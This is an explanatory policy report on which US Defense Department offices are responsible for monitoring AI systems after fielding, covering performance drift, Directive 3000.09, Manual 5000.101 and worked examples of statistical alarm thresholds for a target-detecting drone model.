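# Who monitors US military AI after it is fielded

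## What monitoring requires and which offices could do it

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly checking whether an AI system in use still performs as it did when it was approved, and reporting the results to someone who can act on them. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, uses AI for tasks such as identifying objects in surveillance images, planning logistics and steering uncrewed vehicles. Testers measure how well such a system works before DoD fields it (puts it into operational use), and monitoring covers the months and years afterward.

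Monitoring AI after deployment is also a young practice outside the military. In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, held three workshops on it for more than 250 people, including DoD staff. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on those workshops and 87 papers. It reports wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but very little agreement on methods or even terms. The paper is mainly about generative AI, though it describes the concepts as relevant to other machine learning. It lists "Who should do monitoring?" as an open question.

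### Why a tested model gets worse

Conventional software follows rules written by a programmer, while a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. Developers might assemble thousands of labeled images of vehicles, then run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model tends to work on inputs that resemble those examples. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's study of the Department of the Air Force, says it is certain that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

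Engineers call the resulting fall in performance "drift." Suppose a drone carries a model that marks vehicles in video, and its developers trained and tested it on footage from deserts and European summers. When snow covers the vehicles' roofs and blurs their outlines, the model marks fewer vehicles than it should, even though the camera and software still work and boxes still appear on the operator's screen.

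Changes in a system's sensors can cause trouble, just as new terrain and weather can. A replacement camera may produce images with different colors or resolution, and an old one may degrade. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists failing sensors and worn materials alongside changed input data. An enemy who learns what the model recognizes can change camouflage or put out decoys. Updating the model can also do harm, even when conditions in the field have stayed the same. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data may yield different models, and compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can alter its behavior. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, directs testers to consider both effects.

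More testing before fielding would catch only some of this. For an aircraft, engineers can define a performance envelope of altitudes, speeds and weather, and they know from physics where behavior changes abruptly, for instance near the speed of sound. They can therefore test a few points and infer what happens between them. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), no comparable theory exists for most machine learning. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and pockets of failure can lie in the middle of the envelope as well as at its edges. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

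### The monitoring chain

Monitoring starts with recording the sensor inputs, the model's outputs, and the operator's responses. The system has to be designed to do this. The National Academies committee pointed out that an aircraft carrying AI needs equipment to record sensor data in a usable form and a way to send the data back to the engineers who retrain the model. Commercial monitoring products mostly assume a constant, fast connection, which forward units often lack. Some makers of self-driving cars reduce the amount of data by saving mainly from moments when the driver and the AI disagreed, and a military system could do something similar.

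Next, someone has to compare the outputs with what was really there, which engineers call the ground truth. For the drone, two measures matter:

- recall = vehicles correctly marked ÷ all vehicles present
- precision = vehicles correctly marked ÷ all objects marked

In an invented example, the model marks 100 objects in test scenes containing 100 vehicles, and 90 of the marks are right. Recall and precision are both 90%. In snow, it marks 67 objects in scenes with 100 vehicles, and 60 are right. Precision is still about 90%, but recall has dropped to 60%. An operator who checks only the boxes on the screen will find them about as accurate as before, because a missed truck has no box to check. To measure recall, somebody must search the unmarked footage or compare it with another source, such as a ground patrol's report. Rao and colleagues count missing ground truth among the main barriers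 to monitoring; labels from real use tend to be late, expensive or unavailable.

It takes less work to compare the incoming images statistically with the training images. This could flag the snow on the first day without any labels. It would show that the inputs had changed, but not whether recall had fallen to 88% or to 60%.

Evaluating the measured result then requires a threshold, and setting the threshold requires a baseline. If nobody tested the model in snow, the only figure available for comparison is the summer one. Small samples can also mislead. A model with a true recall of 90% will find nine or fewer of twelve vehicles about one time in nine by chance, assuming misses are independent. A usable threshold therefore has to state how large a fall counts and how much evidence is needed to establish it. Workshop participants asked for such "deviation thresholds", and some doubted that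 anyone had set baselines.

Someone must then decide whether to keep using the model, restrict its use or switch it off. Restricting it might mean flying the drone as before but having analysts watch all the winter footage themselves. The right choice depends on the alternative, since a model that finds 60% of vehicles may still be better than no model, provided everyone knows the figure. The Department of Defense manual requires test organizations to support alerts, shut-off mechanisms and the ability to revert to an earlier version. Reverting helps when an update caused the problem, but not when the cause is snow, which the earlier version cannot handle either.

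Last, someone repairs the model and tests it again. Engineers collect and label winter images, retrain the model, and check the new version in both snow and the old conditions, since improving accuracy in one can reduce it in the other. How much retesting is enough is a matter of judgment. The National Academies committee expected the amount to depend on the size of the change. But it agreed with DoD's operational test office that mission-critical and safety-critical systems, especially those capable of lethal effects, need an operational test before any substantive update reaches users.

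The framework by Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked in DoD's AI office, includes much the same tasks under the name "maintain assurance": monitor, collect information, review it, manage changes, reassess, and deal with incidents. By design, it doesn't assign these tasks to anyone; each program's assurance plan is supposed to specify who does them.

### How DoD ordinarily buys, tests and sustains a system

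DoD's usual process for buying equipment clearly assigns responsibility for testing until a system is fielded. A large program moves through formal decisions called milestones. Milestone B opens detailed engineering, during which developmental testers check the design against its specifications. Milestone C permits a first, limited production run. Operational testers then have ordinary service members use the system under realistic conditions, and senior officials study the results before approving full-rate production. After that, the system enters "operations and support", the long phase of spare parts, repairs and software patches. In the traditional Air Force sequence, a system that fails its operational test returns to developmental testing, and one that passes is fielded. The service later declares initial operational capability and then full operational capability. The full declaration,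 which can come years after the initial one, marks the end of development and testing.

A test before fielding is scheduled and has a written plan with pass criteria, and an official waits for the result before signing the next decision. If nobody runs the test, the program stops and people notice, but the program continues if nobody checks the drone's recall in its third winter.

DoD mechanics inspect engines in service and programmers fix reported bugs, but this work responds to wear that an inspector can find or a fault that a user has reported, and the drone in the snow presents neither. The National Academies committee called continuous testing in operation "a fundamental departure" from Air Force practice. Such testing also affects budgets. The DoD guidebook tells planners to keep and fund test teams, tools and facilities that a program would normally shrink or close once its system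 was in the field. Weak monitoring predates AI. In a report on federal AI purchases, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed performance monitoring among the long-standing problems of government buying and models that degrade over time as a newer concern.

Some AI skips much of this sequence. DoD has faster routes for software and urgent needs, and units can receive AI as an addition to something they already use. Project Maven, DoD's best-known effort to analyze surveillance imagery with AI, went outside the normal acquisition process to supply capabilities to an Air Force intelligence system already in the field. DoD Directive 3000.09 requires extra reviews for autonomous weapons, including one before fielding.

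### Five candidates for the job

The program office is the team, led by a program manager, that buys a system, funds its upkeep and manages its contracts. It reports through an acquisition chain to the head of its component (a military department, defense agency or other major part of DoD). It can see the requirements, the test reports and whatever the contract requires the vendor to provide, but it usually has little direct contact with the system's daily use.

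The system's users, the units that operate it, answer to their military commanders. Only these units see its outputs alongside the real situation, so they are often the first to suspect a problem. But they seldom have the test data or specialists needed to tell a real decline in performance from a brief run of poor results.

Operational testers work at two levels. Each military service has its own operational test agency, separate from the program office whose product it judges. Above these agencies is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983. It answers to the Secretary of Defense and also reports to Congress, and it lost much of its staff in 2025. Testers can see how a system performed under controlled conditions, including on test data withheld from the developer, but between tests they depend on others for information.

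The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for DoD-wide AI policy and guidance. Since August 2025 it has reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. It has the broadest view, across many components and through the shared data platforms it provides, but it knows little about a particular drone in one unit beyond what the component tells it.

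The vendor answers to its owners and, under the terms of its contract, to the government. It knows the model best, including the training data and the failed earlier versions. But it may know nothing about what happens in the field, because a developer learns how customers use a model only if it runs the service itself or the customers tell it. Whether DoD may share operational data with the vendor, and what the vendor must share in return, depends on security rules and data rights (the government's legal permissions to use and pass on what a contractor delivers).

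### Four meanings of ownership

When an official says that an office "owns" monitoring, they may mean any of four things. The office may set the standard, deciding what to measure, how often, and what result is unacceptable. It may collect and label the data and calculate the figures. It may pay for the analysts and computers, and for the retraining that a bad result makes necessary. Or it may have authority to act on the result by restricting the system, withdrawing it or ordering a repair. The workshop participants made a similar distinction when they asked separately who monitors, who fixes incidents and, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

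In the drone example, all four can belong to different people or offices. The CDAO's guidance might recommend tracking recall, and the program manager, with advice from the test agency, might set 80% as the minimum in the monitoring plan. Analysts in the unit would have to search unmarked footage for missed vehicles on top of their regular duties. The program office would pay for labeling winter images and retraining the model, most likely through a contract with the vendor. The unit's commander could immediately ground the drone in snow, but could not order the vendor to change the model, because that instruction has to go through the program office and its contracting officer. If the contract doesn't cover retraining, the commander can keep the drone on the ground or fly it at 60% recall until retraining is funded.

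## What Directive 3000.09 assigns for autonomous weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy usually called Directive 3000.09, assigns parts of this work for weapons that choose their own targets or help an operator choose them. It took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a 2012 directive with the same name and number.

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, reviews and, since 2023, monitoring. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, though people often think it does one or the other. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank,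 made this point about the 2012 version, and the same is true of the 2023 version.

### Which systems it covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ..." A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find potential targets, rank them, time the shot or guide the missile. The monitoring duties apply to both kinds.

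They don't apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms, or any other autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The surveillance drone that misses trucks in the snow is outside the directive because it carries no weapon. If the Air Force armed the drone with a missile and used the same model to identify vehicles for a crew who picked the target, the drone would become a semi-autonomous weapon system. The directive would then require someone to provide for monitoring, even though the model's performance in snow would be the same.

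The same line leaves out most intelligence analysis. Software that searches satellite images for missile launchers is not a weapon system merely because a targeting cell later uses its results. The proper scope of this exclusion is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026, argues that the definition depends on what a system does, but that officials still apply it to the drone or munition that delivers the force. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones could soon select and engage targets exactly as the directive defines it. CSIS wants the definition to cover such software explicitly, which would also bring it under the monitoring duties. A tool that only advises human analysts could still be excluded.

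### The monitoring duties

The component that owns the weapon has the central duty. Under paragraph 3.d, it must "provide for monitoring" to identify when a change in the weapon's design or operational environment calls for more testing. Paragraph 2.9.b(3) repeats this duty for the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies. Paragraphs 2.3.h and 2.5.d require USD(R&E) and DOT&E to coordinate on the same task. The phrase "provide for" lets a component do the monitoring itself or assign it to a program office, a test agency or a contractor.

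The extra testing has a narrow purpose, which is to give confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If the armed drone's precision falls and it starts marking tractors as military trucks, that could lead to an unintended engagement. If its recall falls, it overlooks enemy trucks, which is a military problem but not an unintended engagement. Read literally, paragraph 3.d would let a component monitor for false identifications without ever measuring how many enemy trucks the drone misses.

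DOT&E could close that gap. Paragraph 2.5.c makes it responsible for standards for "data collection post-fielding and monitoring and assessment by programs". This wording is not limited to unintended engagements, so a standard could also require programs to measure missed targets. It is also not limited to programs on DOT&E's oversight list, unlike the neighboring paragraphs on evaluating weapons and approving test plans. The words "by programs" are the directive's clearest indication that programs should do the daily work.

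Paragraph 3.c covers the period after initial operational testing. DOT&E directs the collection of system data, though the paragraph does not specify who collects it. Any further change to the weapon needs enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. Testers look in particular for new operating states. If an update lets the drone keep tracking a vehicle after losing its radio link, for example, testers must determine how it behaves in that condition, and DOT&E may call for a new operational test of the whole system.

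Paragraph 3.c requires retesting when the weapon itself changes, as with a software update. Only the component's monitoring duty covers a change in the surroundings, such as snow. The directive sets no starting point for that duty, whereas paragraph 3.c applies after initial operational testing. This could matter for prototypes, because the directive treats them as fielded once they are in operational use, and one may reach a unit before that testing.

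Directive 3000.09 refers to drift most directly in its rules for senior review, an extra approval that some autonomous weapons need. Before fielding, the reviewing officials must verify that a "monitoring regime is in place" to identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use. They must also verify that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in service. Officials make both checks at one point in time, before any monitoring in the field has begun.

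Sorted by the four meanings of ownership, the duties look like this:

| Meaning of ownership | Who | Duty | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | DOT&E | Sets standards for data collection after fielding and for monitoring by programs | 2.5.c |
| Setting the standard | DOT&E | Oversees standards for testing changes after initial operational testing | 2.5.a |
| Setting the standard | USD(R&E) | Oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability | 2.3.b |
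| Doing the monitoring | Owning component, coordinating with USD(R&E) and DOT&E | Provides for monitoring | 2.3.h, 2.5.d, 2.9.b(3), 3.d |
| Doing the monitoring | Owning component | Tests changes to the weapon | 2.9.b(2), 3.c |
| Doing the monitoring | CDAO | Monitors and evaluates AI capabilities and advises the Secretary of Defense | 2.8.a |
| Paying for it | Nobody named | None | None |
| Acting on the result | DOT&E | Directs data collection and further testing | 3.c |
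| Acting on the result | Three senior officials | Verify the monitoring regime before approving fielding, where senior review applies | 4.1.d(2) |
| Acting on the result | Nobody named | Restricts or withdraws a fielded weapon whose performance has fallen | None |

### What the text leaves open

The directive specifies very little of what an official would need to know to carry out these duties: who does the work, how often, what result is bad enough to matter, who is told about it and who pays.

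Directive 3000.09 assigns the component's duty to officials such as the Secretary of the Navy. It doesn't mention program managers, and it gives no monitoring task to the units that use the weapons. It also sets no interval for monitoring. The only things components must review "periodically" are training, tactics and doctrine, and the directive doesn't define the period.

The directive mentions thresholds once, in a paragraph about research and development priorities. Under that paragraph, 2.3.b, USD(R&E) oversees the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive contains no figures, does not connect the thresholds to monitoring, and sets no consequence for falling below one.

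The directive does not require components to report their monitoring results to anyone. The only expenses it assigns are those of the working group that advises on senior reviews. Each member's home organization pays that member's expenses, including travel.

Some of these omissions are normal for a directive, which sets policy and leaves the details to documents such as DoD Manual 5000.101 and to individual test plans. A single recall threshold for every torpedo, drone and missile interceptor would make no sense. That reasoning applies less to reporting and funding, because DoD could have required every component to report its results each year and to budget for monitoring, whatever the weapon.

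The instruction to "identify and address" is also limited, because the component only has to address a need for more testing. If the new test goes badly, the directive does not assign anyone the decision to restrict the weapon or take it out of service, apart from the combatant commanders' general duty to use weapons in line with their testing and approval. The directive does require clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, and it incorporates DoD's AI ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But it does not set a level of performance at which someone must switch the weapon off.

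### Whether the CDAO and the component have the same job

Under paragraph 2.8.a, the CDAO "monitors and evaluates AI capabilities in and cybersecurity for" autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and advises the Secretary of Defense. Read alone, this appears to duplicate the component's job, since both would be monitoring the same model in the same weapon.

The paragraph's references suggest something more limited. One is to a provision on system safety, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity, and the other is to DoD's cybersecurity instruction. Neither covers how accurately a model recognizes targets in the field. The wording probably comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which directed DoD's Chief Information Officer to "monitor, evaluate, and provide advice to the Secretary of Defense regarding information assurance". The 2023 version seems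 to have reused that sentence for the CDAO and added AI capabilities.

If so, the CDAO monitors such weapons across DoD and advises the Secretary, while the component monitors each weapon. This is the more sensible reading, but the text doesn't require it. The two duties still overlap as written, and no paragraph puts either office in the lead. The component must coordinate its monitoring with USD(R&E) and DOT&E but not with the CDAO, and the directive doesn't require it to send the CDAO operational data. Without that data, the CDAO can evaluate little beyond what the component chooses to share. The August 2025 reorganization may have eased this problem in practice, since the CDAO now works for USD(R&E), with whom the component must coordinate.

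### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons that need senior review go through it twice, once before formal development, which starts at Milestone B for a major program, and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering joins them for the first. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second, when the three officials check for a monitoring regime.

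Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel (equipment rather than people) as targets
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions
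- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, to materiel

This exemption lifts only the senior review. Section 3, which contains the duties to test, retest and monitor, applies whichever acquisition route a program took and whether or not DoD's central test offices oversee it. For example, the Navy can skip senior review for a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it, but it still has to provide for monitoring the gun.

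Officials outside the Navy don't have to check the gun, so no under secretary has to confirm that its monitoring regime exists. DoD's acquisition guidance is supposed to require a written record of why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. That record would explain why the weapon had no senior review, but it need not describe any monitoring.

### When a changed weapon goes back for review

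A modified version of a weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. It then goes through both stages again. Adding autonomy to a conventional weapon can also trigger the review.

Suppose the Air Force gave the drone an autonomous attack mode, and senior officials approved it for deserts and European summers. Sending a modified version to fight in an Arctic winter could well require another review, because the intended environment would have changed. If the original approval already covered winter, engineers who retrained the model on snowy images would have to retest it under Section 3 but might not need new signatures. The directive contains no measure of "substantially". The component submits weapons for review,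 so it makes the initial judgment, and it can ask the working group for advice.

The rule for reopening an approval concerns modified weapons and the conditions in which DoD intends to use them, so a decline in performance does not reopen one by itself. If an unmodified weapon works less well in an environment that officials had approved, the directive requires at most more testing.

### The waiver for urgent military need

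The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries who take part in reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that favors a treaty on autonomous weapons, counted this among the directive's significant loopholes.

A waiver can lift both the requirements of Section 4, including the check for a monitoring regime, and the related approval rule in paragraph 1.2.c. It cannot lift Section 3, so the component must still monitor a weapon fielded under a waiver. But a weapon needed urgently is also likely to have had the least testing, and it would enter service without the only outside check on whether monitoring was ready. The waiver provision sets no expiry date and does not require the officials to hold the review later.

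The 2012 directive's waiver provision made an exception for a weapon's legal review, which could not be waived. The 2023 provision omits that exception, but a separate paragraph requires legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the waiver doesn't apply to that requirement.

### Whether any weapon has gone through the review

DoD officials repeatedly indicated that the review introduced in 2012 had never taken place. Human Rights Watch quoted a DoD spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, then the DoD official in charge of the policy, confirmed in 2022 that no component had yet triggered the full process.

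Little information has come out since. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described DoD as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons the review process has involved. As of early December 2026, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review, but a review could have happened without outsiders learning of it.

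This limits what one can conclude about the monitoring check. Perhaps no official has ever had to decide whether a monitoring regime was good enough. For weapons that are exempt or have a waiver, only the component's own duty under Section 3 remains, and the directive does not require anyone outside the component to verify that the component has met it.

### What the 2023 revision added

The 2012 directive already required testing of changes made after initial operational testing. Software updates, for example, had to pass a regression test, which repeats earlier checks to find anything the update has broken. But the directive did not require components to monitor fielded weapons or collect data from them, nor did it require senior reviewers to check for a monitoring regime. It required no further testing of a weapon that had not been modified, even if battlefield conditions had changed.

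The revision changed little in the rules on what DoD may build. When it came out, an official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that despite its extra pages, flow chart and working group, the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The change was larger for fielded weapons. The monitoring duty, the DoD-wide standards for data collection after fielding and the check for a monitoring regime were all new.

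The revision created an outside check on monitoring, but it also let more weapons avoid that check by adding the exemption for weapons that defend remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and required a review of it every year. CSIS noted that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. The press had not reported a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text still appears to be in force.

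The memorandum could strengthen or weaken the monitoring rules. Its main aim is to get AI into use faster, but it also requires DoD and the intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That goes further than the 2023 directive, whose monitoring duty leads only to more testing. But the definition describes a capability and gives no office the job of using it. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and repairing degraded performance, but doesn't use the term elsewhere in its public text. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may use it.

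Some senators worried that a revision of the directive would prioritize speed. In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked what protections would accompany a revision that sped up fielding or shortened testing, and warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians. Less testing before fielding would also leave more failures for monitoring to find afterward, so a revision that cut testing without strengthening monitoring would weaken both safeguards.

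DoD can revise a directive on its own authority, which is one reason to put the directive's requirements in statute. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposed statutory requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* then reported that a Senate panel had approved text that would write the existing review into law.

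On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that DoD wants the command to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, and planned to consult Congress by the end of 2026 on giving it acquisition and "service-like" authorities. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for monitoring, while other combatant commands appear mainly as users of weapons. If the new command starts buying and owning drones, DoD will have to add it to that list when it rewrites the directive, or decide which service remains responsible for monitoring them.

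## Program offices and the units that use the systems

Directive 3000.09 makes components responsible for monitoring but doesn't mention program managers. Their duties appear in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The units that use the systems have far fewer written duties.

### What Manual 5000.101 covers

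Douglas Schmidt, then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approved the manual under his office's charter and Directive 3000.09. The manual implements the policy in DoD Instruction 5000.98, which sets the general rules for operational testing. Because it comes from a test office, the manual describes monitoring mainly as a way to find out when a system needs another test.

The manual covers many more systems than the directive. It applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway, to secret programs with special access controls, and to programs outside the standard process, such as missile defense. It also covers systems that aren't weapons, including two that the directive leaves out: the unarmed drone that misses trucks in the snow and a model that predicts when a truck will need new brakes.

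The manual's main limit is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the drone's does. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. DOT&E plans to update the manual once methods for testing these types mature. Until then, the manual does not require a program office that fields a chatbot for planning staff to write a monitoring plan for it. An armed vehicle that picks targets with a reinforcement-learning model would still fall under Directive 3000.09, so the component fielding it would have to provide for monitoring without the manual's more detailed instructions.

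The manual appears to be in force. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still included it with its original date and no amendments. The department's list of instructions still included Instruction 5000.98 in late August. Both documents could change soon. *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*, from the market-analysis service GovWin IQ, reports that DoD plans to update its 5000-series instructions as part of an effort to cut regulation and move faster.

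### What the program manager must plan

Paragraph 3.7.a(3) of the manual requires a program manager to write a strategy for maintaining the system after deployment. The strategy must include reporting on how the fielded system performs and "the criteria that will trigger" new operational or live-fire testing. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon destroys its target. Paragraph 3.7.a(5) also requires the manager to have a strategy to keep unfamiliar input data from harming the model's behavior.

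Paragraph 4.1.a(11) adds a "system monitoring plan", which must identify and address changes in the system's design or environment that may call for more testing. The plan belongs in the program's test strategy. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), sets more detailed rules for that strategy. The strategy must also list the measures that will have to be rechecked in service, because sensors, data feeds and threats change.

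The monitoring plan's wording closely follows Directive 3000.09, but the manual omits the directive's narrow focus on unintended engagements. Under the manual, monitoring leads to operational testing, which also covers whether the system does its job. A drone that overlooks enemy trucks could need a new test even if it never marks a tractor by mistake.

The requirement for data pipelines, the equipment and software that carry recordings from the field to the engineers, is weaker. The manager's long-term plan must "include the feasibility of developing data pipelines" to update the AI as missions change. A study that found a pipeline too expensive would seem to meet this requirement, although a separate paragraph requires the manager to provide infrastructure for testing and retraining.

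The manual doesn't set a threshold, a sample size or an interval between checks. Leaving these to each program makes sense, because the same figures wouldn't easily suit both a mine detector and a maintenance forecast. But it also lets a program meet the requirement with a trigger that almost never goes off. The manual also doesn't specify who receives the performance reports, or require anyone to restrict the system while waiting for a new test.

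### A trigger rule in numbers

Suppose DoD approved the drone's model at 90% recall, and the program manager wants to know whether recall has fallen to 80%. Each month, analysts assemble 100 confirmed targets, which are vehicles that a source other than the model showed were present. They count how many the model marked and raise an alarm if the count is 84 or lower.

Even a healthy model won't mark exactly 90 vehicles every time. If its true recall is r, and missing one vehicle doesn't affect the chance of missing another, the probability of an alarm is a binomial sum:

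P(alarm) = Σ C(100, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(100 − k), for k from 0 to 84

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles out of 100. When r = 0.9, the sum is about 0.04, so a healthy model sets off a false alarm in about one check out of 25. When r has fallen to 0.8, the sum is about 0.87, so a single check detects the fall about seven times in eight.

| Confirmed targets | Alarm if the model finds | False alarm at 90% recall | Catches a fall to 80% |
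|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 or fewer | 4% | 87% |
| 100 | 79 or fewer | 0.1% | 44% |
| 25 | 20 or fewer | 10% | 58% |
| 25 | 19 or fewer | 3% | 38% |

A manager who considers anything below 80% unacceptable has to set the alarm well above 80, and accept some false alarms, to catch a fall to 80% reliably. A model whose true recall is exactly 80% will find 80 or more of the 100 vehicles in over half of all checks, and an alarm set at 79 would miss the fall each time.

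If each check has a 4% chance of a false alarm, a healthy model has about a 39% chance of at least one in twelve monthly checks. Grounding the drones or ordering a full operational test after every alarm would be wasteful, so a sensible plan would have analysts draw a second sample first.

### When the monitor sees only part of the data

Now suppose the unit forwards only a quarter of its footage, and the analysts can confirm 25 targets a month. They set the alarm to go off when the model gets 19 or fewer right, which keeps false alarms rare, but they miss the same fall to 80% in more than six checks out of ten. Raising the threshold to 20 catches the fall more often, but the alarm then also goes off in one check out of ten when the model has not degraded.

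Passing a check therefore means much less when the sample is small. Suppose the analysts start out thinking it equally likely that recall is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. If a check then raises no alarm, their estimate of the chance of a fall should drop to about 12% if the check covered 100 targets, but only to about 39% if it covered 25. A monthly report that lists only "no alarm" would look the same in both cases.

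The analysts could combine four months of data to get back to 100 targets, but by then the winter may be over. They could also combine data from four units flying the same drone in similar weather. No single unit can do this, so an office that receives data from all of them has to do it.

A larger sample doesn't help if the collection method hides the model's misses. If the model marks 80 of 100 trucks in the snow, analysts may confirm those 80 by looking at the boxes, while a patrol happens to report five of the 20 the model missed. The records would then contain 85 confirmed trucks, so the model's recall would appear to be 94% when it is actually 80%. Ten times as much data collected this way would produce the same wrong figure with more apparent precision.

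To avoid this error, analysts can choose footage at random and search all of it, including the parts without boxes. If a truck appears on average once every half hour, they have to search about 50 hours of footage to find 100 trucks. They also need footage from different days and places. If all 100 trucks come from one convoy on one snowy afternoon, whatever hides one truck from the model probably hides the others, so analysts learn little about how the model performs during the rest of the winter.

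A program manager's plan to retest a system if recall falls below 85% also needs to state how many confirmed targets each check uses and how analysts select them, and it needs someone with access to the footage. Whether the trigger works depends mostly on these details.

### What commanders must do

Combatant commanders are the senior officers who direct US operations in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as special operations. Paragraph 2.12 of Directive 3000.09 requires them to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in keeping with the weapons' design, testing, operator training and approval. They must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that requires senior review unless that use or modification has been approved. The paragraph does not require commanders to measure a weapon's performance or report a decline.

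The duty to use a weapon consistently with its testing could still lead a commander to stop using it. If testers never flew the armed drone in snow, using it in snow is arguably inconsistent with its testing. But the commander would have to know what the tests covered. Manual 5000.101 requires the test strategy to include model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, which would help if they reached the unit.

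Commanders can also pass operational needs up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US military officer. That route is for deciding what DoD should buy or develop, so it is poorly suited to reporting a recent drop in a model's performance.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed systems, so commanders don't have these duties for them. Manual 5000.101 does apply, but it directs components to carry out its procedures through acquisition executives, program managers and test organizations, not operating units. A commander can ground an unarmed drone, but neither document requires the commander to tell the program office why.

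### What operators can and cannot detect

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon interfaces to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". Manual 5000.101 has operational testers evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior, including when a system operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Both requirements help but have limits. For example, a status display can correctly show that the camera, processor and radio link are working while the model fails to detect a third of the trucks.

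Operators readily notice a frozen screen, a delay, or a box around a tractor, and they may notice that the software behaves differently after an update. They can also judge whether its output is useful, which a recall figure may not show. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of an AI system may not track how well it performs in operations (CNAS 2025). For example, the drone's recall could stay at 90% while its marks began to appear too late for the crew to act on them.

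Crews are poorly placed to notice objects the system misses, and relying on the boxes it draws gives them less reason to search the rest of the picture. A slow decline in performance is also hard to see. Crews change, and a new crew that has only flown the drone at 80% recall may take that for normal.

Even a crew that suspects a problem usually can't identify the cause. The model may have drifted, the lens may be dirty, or the crew may have started flying higher. The program office or the vendor usually has to find the cause by running the model on old and new footage. Users' reports are therefore most useful as a reason to investigate. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that recall is still high enough.

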